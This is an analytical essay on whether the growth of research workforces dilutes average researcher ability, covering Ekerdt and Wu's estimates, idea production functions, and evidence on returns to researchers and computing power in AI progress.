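The November 2024 version of Ekerdt and Wu's paper estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The May 2024 draft put the fall at 60%. The paper is now forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, and its July 2026 supplement gives a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

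The estimate covers only quality dilution, the change in who becomes a researcher. It holds the distribution of ability in the population fixed, so it leaves out better schooling, better computers and anything else that made everyone more productive. It therefore does not mean that researchers in 2021 knew half as much or worked half as well as those of 1960.

The data imply that each extra researcher added about a fifth as much ability as an average researcher in 1960. In 2021 the United States had about 285 researchers for every 100 it would have had at the 1960 share. Average ability was 52.6% lower, so those 285 had the combined ability of 135 average researchers from 1960. The extra 185 people therefore added as much ability as 35 would have in 1960. In a simple model where a field hires the best people first from a pool with a Pareto distribution of ability, a fall this large would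 require a tail exponent of about 1.4, which is a heavier tail than physicists' citations show.

But the people on the border of research earn only about 5% less than other researchers, a gap that seems too small if they have only a fifth of the ability. Ekerdt and Wu reconcile the two findings by attributing almost all of the fall in average ability to the expansion of college. In their model, college graduates in 1960 were a small and very able group, and as college expanded, average ability fell in all graduate occupations, including research. Graduates' choices between research and other jobs slightly raised researchers' average ability, because a smaller share of graduates chose research and those less suited to it went elsewhere.

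This distinction matters more than the 52.6% for a laboratory that wants to grow. Ekerdt and Wu's evidence suggests that recruits who already have degrees and good jobs in other professions will be only slightly weaker than the laboratory's current staff. Average ability falls sharply when a country fills research posts with people who previously would not have gone to college.

### How much depends on the assumptions

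Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay rather than observing it directly. They rely mostly on the rise in earnings inequality among graduates. They reason that a small group from the very top of the ability distribution earns fairly similar amounts, while a larger group that reaches further down earns more varied amounts. They assume that selection caused the entire rise in inequality among graduates since 1960, and acknowledge that large departures from this assumption would bias the result. Inequality could also have risen for other reasons, such as a stronger superstar effect in larger markets.

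A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. It includes only the choice of college and the November 2024 estimate of how much people differ. In every row, graduates rise from 10.5% to 37% of workers.

| Assumption | Fall in graduates' average ability |
|---|---|
| The most able attend college first, and selection explains all of the rise in inequality | 55% |
| The most able attend first, but selection explains only half of the rise | 45% |
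| Ability correlates at only 0.5 with the tendency to attend, and people differ as much as in the first row | 36% |

A large error about the cause of inequality would change the estimate fairly little. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the most able people went to college first. In 1960, many able Americans did not go because they were poor, Black or female. Only 9% of white women in the labour force had a degree then, compared with 47% in 2021, and many of the later graduates must have been as able as the men who attended in 1960.

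Ekerdt and Wu checked whether differences between groups could change the result. One extreme version of the model attributes every difference between men and women, and between white and other workers, to ability rather than barriers, and still gives a 53.1% fall in average research ability. A similar version for immigrants and people born in the United States gives a fall of 31.7% between 1970 and 2021, compared with 37.6% in the standard model. Ekerdt and Wu regard these versions only as limits, because the second implausibly implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than about 95% of people born in the United States. The groups also don't distinguish people by family income, which research on "lost Einsteins" found to matter greatly for who becomes an inventor.

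Independent evidence, however, supports the strength of selection into college in Ekerdt and Wu's model. Carneiro and Lee estimated in 2011 that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model implies 32%.

### Why this matters for estimates of phi

Economists estimate the knowledge exponent φ from how much research labour a country has needed to keep productivity growing. If they overstate the growth of that labour, they also overstate how fast ideas become harder to find.

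Suppose the rate of discovery is proportional to effective research labour and productivity grows at a steady rate. Then:

φ = 1 − (h − q)/g

Here h is the yearly growth of headcount, q is the yearly fall in researchers' average ability, and g is the yearly growth of productivity. A fall of 49% over 57 years gives a q of about 1.2%, as does a fall of 52.6% over 61 years. Ignoring dilution means setting q to zero, which makes the estimate of φ too low.

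Once researchers' share of the workforce stops rising, their number can grow only as fast as the population, at rate n. Productivity growth then settles at n/(1 − φ). The first row of the table uses an example from Ekerdt and Wu's January 2025 slides, in which productivity grows 1.5% a year and the population grows 1%. This example implies headcount growth of about 2.6% a year. The second row applies the same formula to the sixfold rise in headcount over 57 years that the November 2024 version reports.

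| Headcount growth per year | φ, ignoring dilution | φ, allowing for it | Long-run growth, ignoring dilution | Long-run growth, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | −0.72 | 0.07 | 0.58% | 1.08% |
| 3.1% | −1.10 | −0.31 | 0.48% | 0.77% |

In the first row, the correction multiplies predicted growth by 1.85, the figure Ekerdt and Wu give for a broad class of growth models. It also changes the sign of φ, which is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder and positive if they make new ones easier. In the second row, φ remains negative and the correction multiplies predicted growth by only 1.6. The correction matters in both rows, but its size depends on which record of headcount one uses. In the May 2024 draft, which had a larger fall in ability, the correction multiplied predicted growth by 2.6.

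Even the corrected predictions are below the 1.5% growth used in the calculation. Part of past growth came from moving a larger share of workers into research, which can't continue forever. If the population grew by 0.3% a year instead of 1%, the first row would give long-run growth of 0.17% without the correction and 0.32% with it, which is nearly double but still small.

The duplication exponent λ does not affect these growth predictions. If crowding reduced the value of each increase in research labour in the past, it will do so in the future too, and the two effects cancel. However, λ does change the estimate of φ.

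### Why dilution stops when the research share stops rising

Ekerdt and Wu call quality dilution "transitional" because it depends on the share of the pool that does research, not on headcount alone. It lowers average ability only while that share is rising, and once the share is constant, average ability stays at the lower level. Duplication depends on how many people are working at once, so it continues to reduce returns as long as the number of researchers grows, even if the share stays fixed. A forecaster who mistakes dilution for duplication will therefore be too pessimistic about a future in which research grows only as fast as the population.

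In their model, the dilution of average ability ends mainly when the share of people who go to college stops rising. In a rich country where most young people already attend, further dilution may be small even if research keeps growing, since universities have few people left to add. A single field, however, can draw people from other fields for a long time while the national research share stays the same, and whether its average ability falls depends on whom it attracts.

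### Test scores, patents and Danish doctorates

Some evidence doesn't depend on pay. The US government gave two generations of young people, first interviewed in 1979 and 1997, an aptitude test used by the armed forces. Ekerdt and Wu found that those who later worked as scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the second generation, while the scores of people in other occupations showed no such change. Almost all of them took the test before starting a career, so their jobs can't have caused the decline. However, it could have a cause other than the growth of science. For example, banks may have begun to recruit more of the best students.

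Patent records point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Ekerdt and Wu compared inventors by the decade of their first patent, using only patents from the first ten years of each career. Their regression estimates that inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s would have received in the same year. Controlling for the field of technology and the number of co-inventors hardly changed the gap. But in any given year, inventors from earlier cohorts have more experience, and they are the ones who kept patenting, while the newer cohort still includes many who will soon stop. Ekerdt and Wu note that a growing need for experience could explain part of the decline.

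A Danish reform in 2002 expanded doctoral enrolment. The economists Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato studied the reform and, according to Ekerdt and Wu's summary, found that the average IQ of people starting doctorates fell substantially as enrolment grew. This is closer to a test of dilution than anything in the American data, because it measures entrants' ability directly and follows a known policy change.

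Total ability can rise even though the average falls, as under perfectly sorted entry. IQ is also only one of the traits that make a good researcher, and a fall in the average score is weak evidence of whether the expansion brought in more people of exceptional ability.

Akcigit and colleagues used the evidence to compare policies. If money for research mostly draws in weaker people, research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict, but education subsidies can make them more effective. The effect of education subsidies on researchers' average ability depends on who receives the money. Scholarships for able students who can't afford university raise the average, even though the expansion of college lowered it, as extra places for students who barely qualify would.

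### Slower renewal in large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) argue that a field can slow down as it grows even if the newcomers are excellent. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly.

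In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The share that went to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who face too many papers rely on well-known work to make sense of them, so they have little time for a new idea that doesn't fit. And when many new ideas appear at once, none gets attention for long enough to become widely known. A good paper by an unknown author is then easy to overlook.

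If this is right, an ordinary newcomer who produces sound work can still slow a field down by adding to what everyone has to read. The finding is consistent with that, but citations can't establish it. Fields usually age as they grow, and an old field may have already made its most important discoveries. A standard method may also collect more citations each year because more people use it. And slower turnover among the most-cited papers doesn't mean slower progress, since a large field may make many valuable improvements without displacing its most famous papers.

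The argument is weakest where a cheap test can replace a reader's judgement. If a new training method achieves the same performance at a fifth less cost, a laboratory can confirm this without knowing who invented it. Someone must still decide to run the test, so attention can remain scarce.

### How much of the decline each explanation can account for

A fall in researchers' average ability can't explain the whole decline in research productivity. For it to explain the decline in chips, average ability would have had to fall to one eighteenth of its level in the early 1970s. The evidence on pay and test scores doesn't suggest a fall that large, and Ekerdt and Wu don't claim one.

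According to the latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, adjusting for ability halves the decline in research productivity that economists had documented for the whole economy. A simple calculation attributes slightly less of the decline to falling average ability. If the number of researchers rises sixfold while growth stays constant, productivity per researcher falls to 17% of its original level. With average ability down by 52.6%, total ability rises 2.8-fold, and productivity per unit of ability falls to 35%. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in average ability then accounts for about 42% of the decline in productivity per researcher. The share is smaller if growth has also slowed.

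The obvious explanation for much of the rest is that the easy ideas have been used up, particularly in chips, where each generation of transistors brings engineers closer to physical limits. This would make research harder for able and ordinary researchers alike, as in Kortum's model. Unlike dilution, it would continue after a field stopped growing, because ideas keep getting harder to find as long as people keep finding them.

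The growth of teams in Soviet-dominated fields of mathematics supports the "burden of knowledge" explanation. This burden can also lengthen training, because researchers need more years to reach the frontier of their field. Longer training fits the patent data about as well as dilution does, since new inventors would produce less in their first ten years even if they were as able as their predecessors. But it can't explain lower scores on a test that people took in their youth. If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, a new researcher will contribute later and depend more on colleagues with other specialities, but need not contribute less over a whole career.

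Ekerdt and Wu repeated their comparison for researchers aged 35 or under and found that earnings inequality had risen by a similar amount. This seems to weaken one rival explanation, that inequality might have grown because older researchers still profit from past inventions while young ones struggle to make new ones. Researchers under 35 haven't had decades to accumulate success, though a few of them may have benefited from bigger markets.

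Crowded attention is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the others, because the number of papers, the age of a field and the amount of knowledge in it tend to rise together. If crowded attention is the cause, splitting a large field into several smaller communities should restore some of the lost progress, which neither dilution nor exhausted ideas would predict. Nobody seems to have tested this convincingly.

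All of these explanations assume that the economy's productivity growth is a fair measure of what researchers discover. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* disputes this. Companies may have become slower to adopt good ideas, or growth may have slowed for reasons unrelated to research. Either way, the economy-wide figures would understate the productivity of both old and new researchers. The record for chips is less open to this objection because it measures the technology itself.

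## The growth of AI's workforce and the pace of AI progress

Researchers can measure progress in AI directly, as they can with chips, instead of inferring it from the productivity of a whole economy. AI's workforce has also grown fast enough for its effect to be visible. But computing power has grown even faster, and most disagreement about what the extra researchers achieved is over how much of the progress to credit to that computing power.

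### Papers, people and chips

Nobody takes a census of AI researchers, so economists use substitutes, such as the number of papers submitted to the main conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received about 1,700 submissions in 2014 and about 21,600 in 2025, growth of 26% a year. This measure counts a researcher who submits five papers five times, and it may miss engineers who keep training runs from crashing. It also leaves out companies that stop publishing, however many researchers they employ.

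Company headcounts have the opposite fault of including salespeople and lawyers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses a still broader measure, the number of Americans employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. This series covers five decades, but most of the people in it never worked on AI.

The table compares some of these series with measures of computing power and progress. Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so a method that halves that requirement doubles the efficiency.

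| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS submissions | 2014–2025 | 1.26-fold |
| OpenAI's staff | 2022–2025 | 2.3-fold |
| Anthropic's staff | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 2022–2025 | 3.7-fold |
| Software efficiency of language models, older estimate | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Software efficiency of language models, newer estimate | Recent years | 6.3-fold |

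The OpenAI figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the newer efficiency estimate, a doubling every four and a half months. It also cites a measure of what models can do, the length of the tasks they complete, which doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Task length reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, so it is less informative about researchers than software efficiency is.

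Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of research labour. Chan and colleagues report that AI models now write most of Anthropic's code, up from a few per cent in January 2025, so a study that extended the headcount series through 2026 would credit people with work the models did.

### From growth rates to returns

Most attempts to estimate what research effort achieves in AI start from a version of the idea production function:

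growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent β (beta) equals 1 − φ and describes how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. If r is 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency compared with the old trend. If r is 2, the same increase in effort eventually quadruples efficiency.

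When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every two years, r is 2. This calculation assumes that the chosen input caused all of the progress.

The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers propose changes, and a network of computers tests them by playing games. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares the number of tests per day with 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. It estimates a λ of 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests per day made progress about 31% faster. It also estimates an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

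This is one of the few direct estimates of λ for software, but it measures input in tests rather than people. The measured input rises when a volunteer lends a faster computer, but not when a new developer proposes better changes without increasing the number of tests. The program's largest improvement came in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The idea came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the effort behind it is also missing from the Stockfish data.

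Other fields have much poorer records. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software, researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a very wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that average and a count of authors. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports central estimates above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. *GATE* (2025), a forecasting model, uses a value of 1.25 based on this work.

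Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to three fields of AI, using the number of papers as the input. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2). The widest interval for the other two fields was 0.4 to 2.7. The average λ behind these estimates was 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, but they hope the ratio r is more reliable than either of its parts.

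There is some reason for that hope, since data on steady growth can reveal the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. American productivity and research have been so closely correlated since 1948 that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. Most data series on AI are shorter and rise just as steadily.

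### How much credit belongs to chips

Ho and Whitfill also tried an approach that includes computing power. They used OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025 and gave computing power a weight of two thirds in research effort, because it accounted for roughly that share of research spending. Growth rates below are logarithmic, so 0.85 means a 2.3-fold rise per year:

r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

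The numerator is the growth of software efficiency, and the denominator combines the growth of spending on computing power (1.3) with the growth of staff (0.85). This r applies when a laboratory adds people and chips together. If it adds only people, the returns are a third as large, about 0.32. Doubling the researchers would then eventually raise software efficiency 25% above its old trend. The same adjustment reduces the estimates based on papers to between 0.4 and 0.6, which implies a gain of 32% to 55%.

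The choice of efficiency estimate matters about as much. If efficiency doubles every four and a half months, and staff and chips are unchanged, the numerator rises from 1.1 to 1.85 and r rises from 0.96 to 1.6.

Douglas and Verstyuk reach a much more favourable conclusion about researchers. They relate the output of AI research, Y, to computing power K and labour L:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

By this formula, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises output by 74%, and one more researcher adds 80% as much as the average researcher does. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that labour's contribution is underappreciated.

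The 0.8 is the share of value added that American research and development firms of all kinds pay to their employees, not an estimate from AI's history. Leading AI laboratories spend a far larger share of their money on chips than those firms do. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, the same formula gives a gain of 26% instead of 74%.

The model fits some long series fairly well, though this is weak evidence for the weight on labour. AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. With an exponent of 0.2 on computing power, its growth alone would make output double every ten years, so any growth in the workforce should have made output rise faster unless something else held it back. Performance on standard tests doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers. Douglas and Verstyuk's model assumes that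 AI's share of all computing power was constant, but they suggest it rose. Sales by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

The most damaging criticism applies to every estimate of r from historical data. Some methods save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so they become more valuable as companies buy more chips, even if nobody has a new idea. Chan and colleagues warn that crediting this gain to research effort makes estimates of r too high. If a third of the measured growth in software efficiency at OpenAI came from larger training runs, r would fall from 0.96 to 0.64.

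Cunningham and colleagues explain why the usual measurements miss this. Economists calculate software progress by subtracting the effect of more computing power from the total improvement. This works only if better methods multiply the value of computing power by the same factor at every scale. In the extreme alternative they describe, better methods help only if a company has enough computing power to use them. A brilliant new researcher might then contribute nothing measurable until the company had more computing power.

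Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Counts of papers or authors may also cover the wrong people. For instance, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that owes a great deal to work in computer vision, which a count of papers on language leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think that research effort probably grew more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

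Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, still regard the estimates as suggestive evidence that fully automated research could accelerate itself, as does Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimates support a more limited conclusion about the value of an additional human researcher. More research effort has probably produced more progress, but the data cannot show whether doubling only the number of people would eventually raise software efficiency by a quarter or more than double it.

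### Two innovations and most of the gains

An estimate of r treats progress as smooth, but a few discoveries might account for most of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which discoveries made language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that software efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the components saved less than half of the computing power, and many saved much less. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the standard design of 2012, but all the components together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, which is a third less on a logarithmic scale. If each team reports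 the improvement from its own method, combining their reports can therefore greatly exaggerate what the teams achieved together.

Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, the gains in small models came to less than 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest in two innovations that matter more as models grow:

- The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, it needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM, and to reach a better one, 29 times less. Extrapolated to the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023, an early version of the Transformer was 352 times as efficient.
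- In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed that companies should train smaller models on more data. By 2023 this made training an estimated 3.7 times as efficient.

These two innovations and the smaller changes together give a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations account for 88% of that gain, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. If the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is right, the two innovations account for about 72% of all progress and the Transformer for 59%, and much of the remainder is unexplained.

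These shares depend on a large extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, while the best model for a typical 2023 computing budget would have had about ten billion. LSTMs might also have scaled better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on Transformers. But the two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key measurement by 25%, so the finding that gains are concentrated is more reliable than the exact percentages.

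This supports the Newton hypothesis less strongly than it first appears to, because progress can be concentrated in a few innovations without being concentrated in a few people. The Transformer paper had eight authors and the Chinchilla paper 22, so at most 30 people wrote the papers behind most of the measured progress. But DeepMind's team trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla result, which took a great deal of computing power and ordinary engineering. And if many groups were trying to replace the LSTM, more researchers meant a better chance that one of them would succeed. The history doesn't show whether the Transformer team was exceptional or whether another group would have found something similar a year later.

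The measure also leaves out much of what ordinary researchers do. Several components that saved little computing power made training more stable, so fewer expensive runs failed. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main steps, saves time and energy without reducing the number of calculations, so the measure excludes it. Small gains also matter more when the size of the task hardly changes. In the public competition to train GPT-2 quickly, many small gains added up to a large speedup.

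The same experiments show that comparing headcount with progress can be misleading. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers for several years without any new ideas. Its software efficiency would still appear to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it would not rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If the number of researchers grew by 26% a year, the usual calculation would give an r of 2.1 from the LSTM measurement, even though the researchers had contributed nothing since the start.

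If the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small models, a newcomer also needs a large share of the chips to discover them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even perform worse at small scale and help only at large scale. A laboratory that gives new recruits only enough computing power for small experiments may therefore see only small improvements from them and wrongly conclude that they lack talent.

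### Whether AI's newcomers are weaker

When an economist calculates r from raw headcount, the result also reflects any change in researchers' average ability. Suppose the number of researchers grew by 26% a year and the calculation gives an r of 1.4. If average ability fell by 5% a year, total ability grew more slowly than headcount, and the ability-adjusted r is 1.8. If average ability rose by 5% a year, the ability-adjusted r is 1.2.

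The uncorrected value is the right one for predicting what the next doubling of headcount will achieve if that doubling changes average ability as much as the last one did. If new researchers no longer dilute average ability, the value is too low. Paper counts partly adjust for ability, because productive people write more papers, but they also rise when researchers split the same work into more papers.

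The field's growth has probably lowered the average ability of its researchers somewhat, unless the talent pool grew just as fast. The field receives 13 times as many papers as it did eleven years ago, and the leading laboratories grew faster still. If OpenAI had hired in strict order of ability from a pool that grew as fast as NeurIPS submissions, and ability followed a power law with a tail exponent of 2, the average ability of its staff would have fallen by about a quarter each year.

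That is close to a worst case. In 2022 OpenAI employed only a small share of the best people in the field, and it could recruit others from Google and the universities. Much higher pay also enlarged the pool. A physicist or trader who would have ignored AI at an academic salary may accept an AI job at a million dollars a year. In the Roy model that Ekerdt and Wu use, average ability rises if these people outnumber the weaker candidates drawn by the same salaries.

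The evidence on pay does little to decide between these possibilities. Douglas and Verstyuk treat average ability as constant, partly because pay in computing occupations has stayed above the general wage level by a steady proportion since 1970. But pay could have followed the same path if average ability fell while demand raised the price of each unit of ability. The occupations they use also include hundreds of thousands of people who do no AI research.

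Conference decisions are poor evidence of whether the quality of papers has changed. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in both 2014 and 2025, but its organisers aim for roughly that proportion, so the rate would stay the same even if every paper became better or worse. Reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions to two committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers they both reviewed.

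The second experiment is mild evidence against the common complaint that growth has ruined reviewing, at least up to 2021. It does not show whether the average author had become weaker, because both committees would judge papers relative to one another even if the whole set were weaker. To detect such a decline, reviewers would have to judge old and new papers together without knowing their dates, which is difficult because a method's age is usually obvious in this field.

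It is easier to show that new hires are inexperienced than that they are less able. After Anthropic grew fivefold in 21 months, at least 82% of its staff had been there for less than 21 months. Since people learn research taste slowly, average performance could fall for a year or two even if every recruit was as talented as the founders. An economist would probably mistake this fall for quality dilution, but performance would recover as the newcomers gained experience.

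Dilution is therefore quite likely among conference authors as a whole but uncertain at the leading laboratories. No study of AI researchers seems to have directly measured the ability of successive groups of entrants, the way Akcigit and colleagues did for Danish doctoral students.

### Small teams, star teams and large computers

If ordinary researchers add little, a small, carefully chosen team should be able to compete with a much larger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far fewer employees than OpenAI, looks like an example. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists how DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months, while using less computing power for training, as one of the puzzles that depend on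 software progress.

DeepSeek's researchers may have been unusually good, but software efficiency was also rising everywhere. If efficiency triples every year, a company that trains an equivalent model four months after a competitor needs about 30% less computing power, even if its researchers are no better. DeepSeek also knew that a model like o1 was possible, which OpenAI had to discover. OpenAI published few details, but knowing that an approach works can save a follower many failed experiments. DeepSeek's success shows that a small team can catch up quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how many researchers a company needs to stay ahead.

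In 2025 Meta made a more deliberate bet on exceptional people by forming a new laboratory around recruits from OpenAI, Google and other competitors. Some of them reportedly received offers worth more than $100 million. Later that year Meta cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division. On the Newton view, replacing many ordinary researchers with a few stars should speed up progress.

Meta's experience can't be used to test this, because the company also raised its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Any improvement in its models since then could come from the star researchers, the additional chips, or managers who stopped projects that were going badly. The stars may also have joined partly because Meta offered them more computing power.

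The same difficulty affects comparisons across many companies. Whitfill and Wu's data on four laboratories include both staff and computing power, but successful companies attract more of both. Scale also distorts comparisons, because a laboratory that trains larger models gains more from the Transformer than a small competitor does, even though both have access to the same paper. Anyone who compares their software efficiency would credit the larger laboratory's researchers with a gain that came from its computing power.

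Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate the effects of computing power from those of researchers. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve a model. They also suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from companies with many chips or repeatedly from the same researchers. If the same people kept making advances after moving to companies with less computing power, that would be much better evidence of lasting differences in ability than anything in the headcount series. To measure the value of ordinary researchers, a laboratory could give several teams the same computing budget, randomly assign additional people to some of them, and compare the teams' progress.

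## Surveys, thought experiments and tests of research judgement in AI

Until a laboratory runs experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose, the best guesses about what an extra researcher adds may come from AI researchers themselves. Forecasters have asked small groups of them, and more recently two teams have tested researchers' judgement directly.

### What researchers guess about people and chips

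In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that computing power kept growing as usual, but that everyone at the company suddenly had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, that the interviewees thought AI would progress between 1.5 and 20 times as fast. Their estimates had a geometric mean of about five.

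The imaginary company has 900 times as much labour of the same ability. In the idea production function, a fivefold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a duplication exponent λ of 0.24, and the lowest and highest answers imply 0.06 and 0.44. At 0.24, doubling the staff would speed up progress by only 18%. But the first doubling probably helps much more than the ninth, so these values are probably too low for ordinary growth in staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which extra researchers don't affect. They therefore double the speed-up for software alone to about ten, which raises λ to 0.34.

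The interviewees also estimated the gains from specific improvements, such as finding bugs before an experiment starts. Multiplied together, those gains come to about 14, nearly three times the direct answer, so the estimate depends heavily on how the interviewer asks the question.

An informal poll about computing power allows a more direct estimate of the marginal researcher's value. Six AI safety researchers guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. Their median answer was 60% of their present speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% for leading companies, where research needs more computing power.

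If a laboratory doubles its staff and buys no chips, each person's computing power halves. If each halving reduces speed by the same proportion, the 40% figure implies that everyone works at 76% of the old speed and total output rises by 52%, so the marginal researcher is worth about 60% of the average. With the 60% figure, output rises by 71% and the marginal researcher is worth 78% of the average. Both estimates leave out duplicated work and assume that the new staff are as able as the existing staff.

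### How unequal research taste is

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paraphrase their question as how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, it was 3.25 times, which AI 2027 rounds to about three.

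This question compares whole companies, so the answers can't be read directly as ratios between two people's output. To go 6.25 times as fast, a company needs about 12 times as many people if λ is 0.75, and 98 times as many if λ is 0.4. A company that could hire only median people would therefore need 12 to 98 of them to replace each of the best, even though a company of the best people is only about six times as fast.

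The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later surveyed 12 people about taste. Its forecasting model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The group warns in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) that only some of the model's values are based on data and the others are "intuitive guesses".

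The ratio of 3.7 fixes the whole distribution. The 99.9th percentile of a bell curve lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of taste, s, is:

s = ln(3.7) / 3.09 = 0.42

The top 1% then hold a share Φ(s − 2.33) of all taste, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. The median researcher has e^(−s²/2) times the mean taste. The table applies these formulas to each estimate. The figures for the survey of eight rest on the assumptions that the answers are ratios between individuals and that "the best" means the best of either 1,000 or 100 people.

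| Estimate | Best relative to median | s | Share of the top 1% | Median as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, AI Futures Model | 3.7 | 0.42 | 2.9% | 91% |
| Taste, survey of eight, best of 1,000 | 3.25 | 0.36 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Ability overall, survey of eight, best of 1,000 | 6.25 | 0.57 | 3.9% | 85% |
| Ability overall, survey of eight, best of 100 | 6.25 | 0.73 | 5.5% | 77% |
| A heavier tail, for comparison | 22 | 1.00 | 9.2% | 61% |

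A ratio of 3.7 is far from a heavy tail. Even among the cooks and mail carriers in Daniel and Todd's review, the top 1% accounted for at least as large a share. If taste adds up across researchers, a laboratory of 1,000 that hires 1,000 people from below the top 1% raises its total taste by 98%, so these hires would be worth almost as much as people chosen at random.

Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless describe taste as heavy-tailed. They have a wider population in mind, since they guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The best person at the company would then have roughly 10 to 33 times the worldwide median. If that person is one in 10,000 across the whole field, the top 1% of the field hold about 4% to 8% of its taste, a moderate tail similar to the one in physicists' citations.

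Selection also changes the lower end of a company's distribution of researchers. Judging by salaries, Kokotajlo and Lifland think the weakest researchers are much closer to the median than the best are. If they are right, a recruit who only just passes the interviews may be nearly as good as a typical colleague.

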